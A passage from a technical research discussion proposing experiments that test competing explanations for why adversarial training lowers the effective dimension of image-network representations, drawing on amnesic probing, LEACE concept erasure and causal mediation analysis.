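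In the last row, adversarial training has cut the response to each fragile feature to 30 per cent of its former size, and so its variance to 0.09. With 40 fragile features, the participation ratio falls from 50 to 17.9, nearly as far as it would if they were gone. But κ falls only from 48 to 43, the same as when five other directions are lost. The features are still in the layer, and a simple classifier could read their values from it. This result fits the idea that training discards fragile features, at least in part, but it also fits the smoothness explanation.

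A researcher could separate the two explanations by adding ten features that are unrelated to the label and too large for the attack to reverse. If adversarial training makes the network smoother in general, its response to these features should shrink too. If training acts only on fragile features, the response should stay the same. The test works only if the standard network still represents the irrelevant features at the layer being studied, so the researcher would need to check this first.

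For photographs, the closest equivalent is the "robust" version of CIFAR-10 that Ilyas and colleagues built. A researcher would use standard training on both this dataset and the control version built from a standard network's features, then measure the dimension of each group of networks' representations on the original test images. If losing fragile features lowers the dimension, networks trained on the robust version should have the lower dimension, even though neither group trained on attacked images. The control is necessary because reconstructing images from activations could itself change what a network learns from them.

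### Removing chosen directions from a trained network

Planting features changes what a network learns. A complementary test starts with a trained standard network and removes the directions that encode the fragile features. If those directions make the network easy to fool, removing them should make it more robust.

The method comes from *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which tests whether a language model uses some property, such as a word's part of speech. It removes the directions that reveal the property from the model's representations and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting words. As a control, it removes the same number of random directions. If removing random directions hurts the predictions as much, the experiment provides no evidence that the model used the property.

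Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, show how much this control matters. They compared ways of removing grammatical information from BERT. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier to predict the property, removes the directions that it uses, and repeats. Mean projection removes one direction per category, running from the average of all the other categories to the average of that one. The unmodified model predicted 94.1 per cent of words correctly. These are its accuracies after each removal:

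| Property removed | Iterative projection | Random, same number | Mean projection | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For two of the three properties, iterative projection removed more than 700 directions and did less damage than removing random directions. The large falls in accuracy therefore do not show that BERT relied on those properties. Mean projection removed between 12 and 45 directions and did more damage than removing random directions every time.

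For effective dimension, the random directions should match the chosen ones in variance as well as number. In spectrum A, the nine leading directions hold 97 per cent of the variance, while nine random directions out of 512 hold about 1.8 per cent on average, so removing the leading nine would do more damage whatever they encoded. A fairer control uses random mixtures of a group of principal components whose average variance is about the same as that of the chosen directions. If the chosen directions hold nearly all the variance, no such group exists and the test cannot be fair.

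Choosing how to remove the directions is also difficult, because features can overlap. If two features' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, projecting out one leaves only 64 per cent of the other's squared length. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) proves that a linear map that removes one and keeps the other intact has to stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1.25. At a similarity of 0.9, the factor is 2.3. This is a serious side effect in a study of robustness, because the map might stretch an attacker's perturbation.

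*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for removing a feature while changing the activations as little as possible on average:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,\big(x - \mathbb{E}[x]\big)$$

Here W rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, P keeps the directions that correlate with the feature after rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Afterwards, no linear classifier can use the activations to predict the feature better than a constant prediction would.

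Suppose two activations have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and only the first correlates with the feature. An ordinary projection sets the first activation to zero. LEACE sets it to half of the second, which is the best linear guess of the first that contains no information about the feature. The average squared change is 25 per cent smaller than with the projection. But a perturbation of length 1 in the second activation now also moves the first by 0.5, which increases the perturbation's total length to 1.12.

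The test would use a standard network trained on the planted data, where the value of every fragile feature is known:

1. Find the directions that correlate with the fragile features, using variation within each class. Otherwise the removal would also erase the robust features that predict the same class.
2. Remove these directions from a middle layer, once with an ordinary projection and once with LEACE.
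3. In separate copies of the network, remove random directions of equal number and variance.
4. Attack each edited network afresh with AutoAttack. Perturbations made for the unedited network would be too weak a test.
5. Supply the values of the fragile features to the next layer again, and retrain that layer. Clean accuracy and vulnerability should both return.

The last step adapts a second control from amnesic probing. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave BERT the missing grammatical labels. Accuracy recovered to about 97 per cent after mean projection or LEACE, but to only 87 per cent for grammatical dependency after iterative projection, so that method must have removed other information too.

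Both LEACE and the minimax method in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) protect only against linear classifiers. The later layers of an image network are non-linear and might still recover the feature, so the researcher should also test whether a small non-linear network can recover it.

### Holding the spectrum fixed during adversarial training

The experiments in the previous section imposed a low dimension and tested for robustness. The complementary experiment is to train adversarially while preventing the dimension from changing. This follows the logic of causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that does not.

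Let t be 1 for adversarial training and 0 for standard training, let M(t) be the dimension that each produces, and let Y(t, m) be the robust accuracy of a network with training t and dimension m. In the notation of Imai and colleagues, the indirect effect δ and the direct effect ζ are

$$\delta(t) = Y\big(t, M(1)\big) - Y\big(t, M(0)\big), \qquad \zeta(t) = Y\big(1, M(t)\big) - Y\big(0, M(t)\big)$$

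The total effect equals δ(1) + ζ(0), and also δ(0) + ζ(1). These formulas include Y(1, M(0)), the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network with the dimension that standard training would have given it, but no ordinary training run produces such a network. Imai and colleagues prove that when the mediator and the outcome are both yes-or-no variables, an experiment that only measures the mediator cannot determine even the sign of the indirect effect without extra assumptions. A correlation between dimension and robust accuracy has the same weakness.

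Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) found in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that part of this is easier with neural networks than with people. They studied gender bias by changing "nurse" to "man" in sentences such as "The nurse said that" and measuring how much of the change in the model's prediction passed through particular neurons. They could run the same sentence with and without the change, whereas a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. A researcher can similarly train the same initial network with and without adversarial training. The only missing results are then those for a network trained one way but with the dimension the other way would produce.

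Imai and colleagues recommend a parallel design, in which one experiment assigns only the treatment and the other assigns both the treatment and the mediator. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) also suggests assigning both when researchers can control the mediator directly. Here the second experiment would train networks by both methods while holding the spectrum at either the standard network's values or the robust network's. These robust accuracies are invented:

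| Training | Spectrum free | Held at standard values | Held at robust values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Adversarial | 50% | 45% | 49% |

With the spectrum held fixed, adversarial training raises robust accuracy from 0 to 49 per cent. The indirect effect through dimension is 4 percentage points under adversarial training (49 − 45) and 2 under standard training (2 − 0), so dimension accounts for very little of the 49-point gain.

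This calculation assumes that the method used to control the spectrum affects robustness only by changing the spectrum. If so, holding each network at the spectrum it would have had anyway should not change its robust accuracy. The table includes this partial check, and the change is at most one point.

The penalty that Nassar and colleagues used to impose a 1/n spectrum could hold the spectrum in place with a different target. Their procedure avoids a full eigenvalue calculation for every batch:

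1. At the start of each epoch, compute the covariance matrix for the whole training set and store its eigenvectors.
2. For each batch, measure the variance along the stored eigenvectors and use it as an estimate of the eigenvalues.
3. Penalise the difference between these estimates and the target.

Three changes would adapt the method to this purpose. The target should be the measured spectrum of a network with the same initialisation. The penalty should cover every eigenvalue, whereas Nassar and colleagues left the first nine free. The penalty should also fix each eigenvalue's share of the total variance rather than its size, so that the network can still respond less strongly overall. Nassar and colleagues used batches 1.5 times as large as the widest layer, which would mean 768 images if that layer had 512 units.

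Fixing the whole spectrum is better than fixing the participation ratio alone, because very different spectra can have the same ratio. It is also more direct than changing the rank of the weights, as Goldblum and colleagues did. But it does not control which features the directions encode, so a network could replace fragile features with robust ones while its spectrum stayed the same.

The penalty may also fail to reach its target. In Nassar and colleagues' deeper networks, it worked well on the last hidden layer but less well on earlier ones. For such cases, Imai and colleagues describe encouragement designs, in which researchers randomly assign a push towards some value of the mediator instead of setting it exactly. Here, researchers would randomly assign the penalty's strength. The resulting estimates apply only to networks whose spectrum responds to the push.

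### Matching the thresholds of class regions

Class regions should be defined by a confidence threshold based on each network's own test images, rather than a fixed threshold of 0.9. For example, the cat region could include every input that a network classifies as a cat with at least as much confidence as it has on 80 per cent of the cat photographs it gets right.

This threshold would be better defined by the gap between the cat score and the highest other score, before the conversion to probabilities. Raising the temperature to 2 halves every gap, including the one at the threshold, so the region stays the same. With ten classes, a threshold on probability may not preserve the region, because changing the temperature can change which of two images has the higher confidence.

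The rest of the measurement should also be the same for every network, including the starting images, the search method and any added noise or momentum. The researcher should report both the participation ratio and how far the search moved each image. If the fall in dimension disappears with matched thresholds, the original result mainly reflected differences in confidence. If the fall remains, distance from the starting noise could still explain part of it.

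### Leaving room for the dimension to fall

In a ten-class network, neural collapse can leave the last layer with only about nine dimensions, which would hide any loss of fragile features.

Measuring every block partly solves this, since earlier layers have not yet combined the features. The first planted-feature experiments should therefore use a middle layer. Comparing networks saved during training would also show whether a difference appears before the features collapse or only afterwards.

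An experiment could also give each image many labels instead of one. If an image has 100 independent yes-or-no labels and the final layer is linear, the features need about 100 dimensions to predict them all correctly, which leaves much more room for a drop than nine dimensions do. The planted version could make 60 labels depend on robust features and 40 on fragile ones. If adversarial training discards the fragile features, the dimension should fall towards 60 and the network should lose accuracy mainly on those 40 labels.

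### What each explanation predicts

The first table covers the treatments that use no attacked images. It shows whether each treatment should reproduce adversarial training's effect on dimension if a given explanation is right. Dimension here means the dimension of class regions for the class-region geometry and lower confidence explanations, and the dimension of activations for the others.

| Explanation | Random noise | AWP alone | Label smoothing | Early stopping | Data without fragile features |
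|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-region geometry | No | No | No | No | Partly, since the network becomes somewhat robust |
| Fragile features discarded | Very little | No | No | No | Yes |
| Smoothness | Partly | If a flatter loss makes the network smoother | No | No | Partly |
| Lower confidence | If confidence falls | If confidence falls | Yes | Partly | If confidence falls |
| Incomplete fitting | If the fit is worse | If the fit is worse | If the fit is worse | Yes | If the fit is worse |
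| More complex boundary | No | No | No | No | No |

The second table covers the other interventions. "Spectrum held" means adversarial training with the activation spectrum held at the standard network's values.

| Explanation | More fragile features planted | Fragile directions removed | Spectrum held | Class thresholds matched | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-region geometry | Regions lose dimensions even with none | Helps only if regions lose dimensions | No clear prediction | Fall remains | Very robust networks with high-dimensional regions |
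| Fragile features discarded | Fall grows with their number | Helps more than random removal | Robustness mostly remains | No clear prediction | Same fall with no fragile features |
| Smoothness | Some fall even with none | Helps if the response to attacks shrinks | Robustness remains and total variance falls | Fall remains | Equally smooth networks with different dimensions |
| Lower confidence | No change in activations | No clear prediction | No change in class regions | Fall disappears | Fall remains at matched thresholds |
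| Incomplete fitting | Rise that disappears with longer training | No clear prediction | Robustness remains | Fall may remain | Difference remains at equal training loss |
| More complex boundary | Rise depends on the boundary, not their number | No clear prediction | Robustness falls | No clear prediction | Robustness remains with the standard spectrum in middle layers |

If holding a layer's spectrum fixed reduces robustness, the interpretation depends on whether adversarial training normally lowers or raises that layer's dimension, so the base comparison has to come first. If it normally lowers the dimension, the loss of robustness suggests that low dimension was helping. If it normally raises the dimension, the loss suggests that the network needed the extra directions, as expected if robustness requires a more complex decision boundary.

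More than one explanation can be right, and their effects can cancel. Suppose a layer's variance is spread equally over 30 directions. Adversarial training removes 10 that encoded fragile features, while a looser fit adds 10 others with the same variance. Every measure of dimension would stay the same, so the controls and the planted-feature test are worth running even if the base comparison finds no change.
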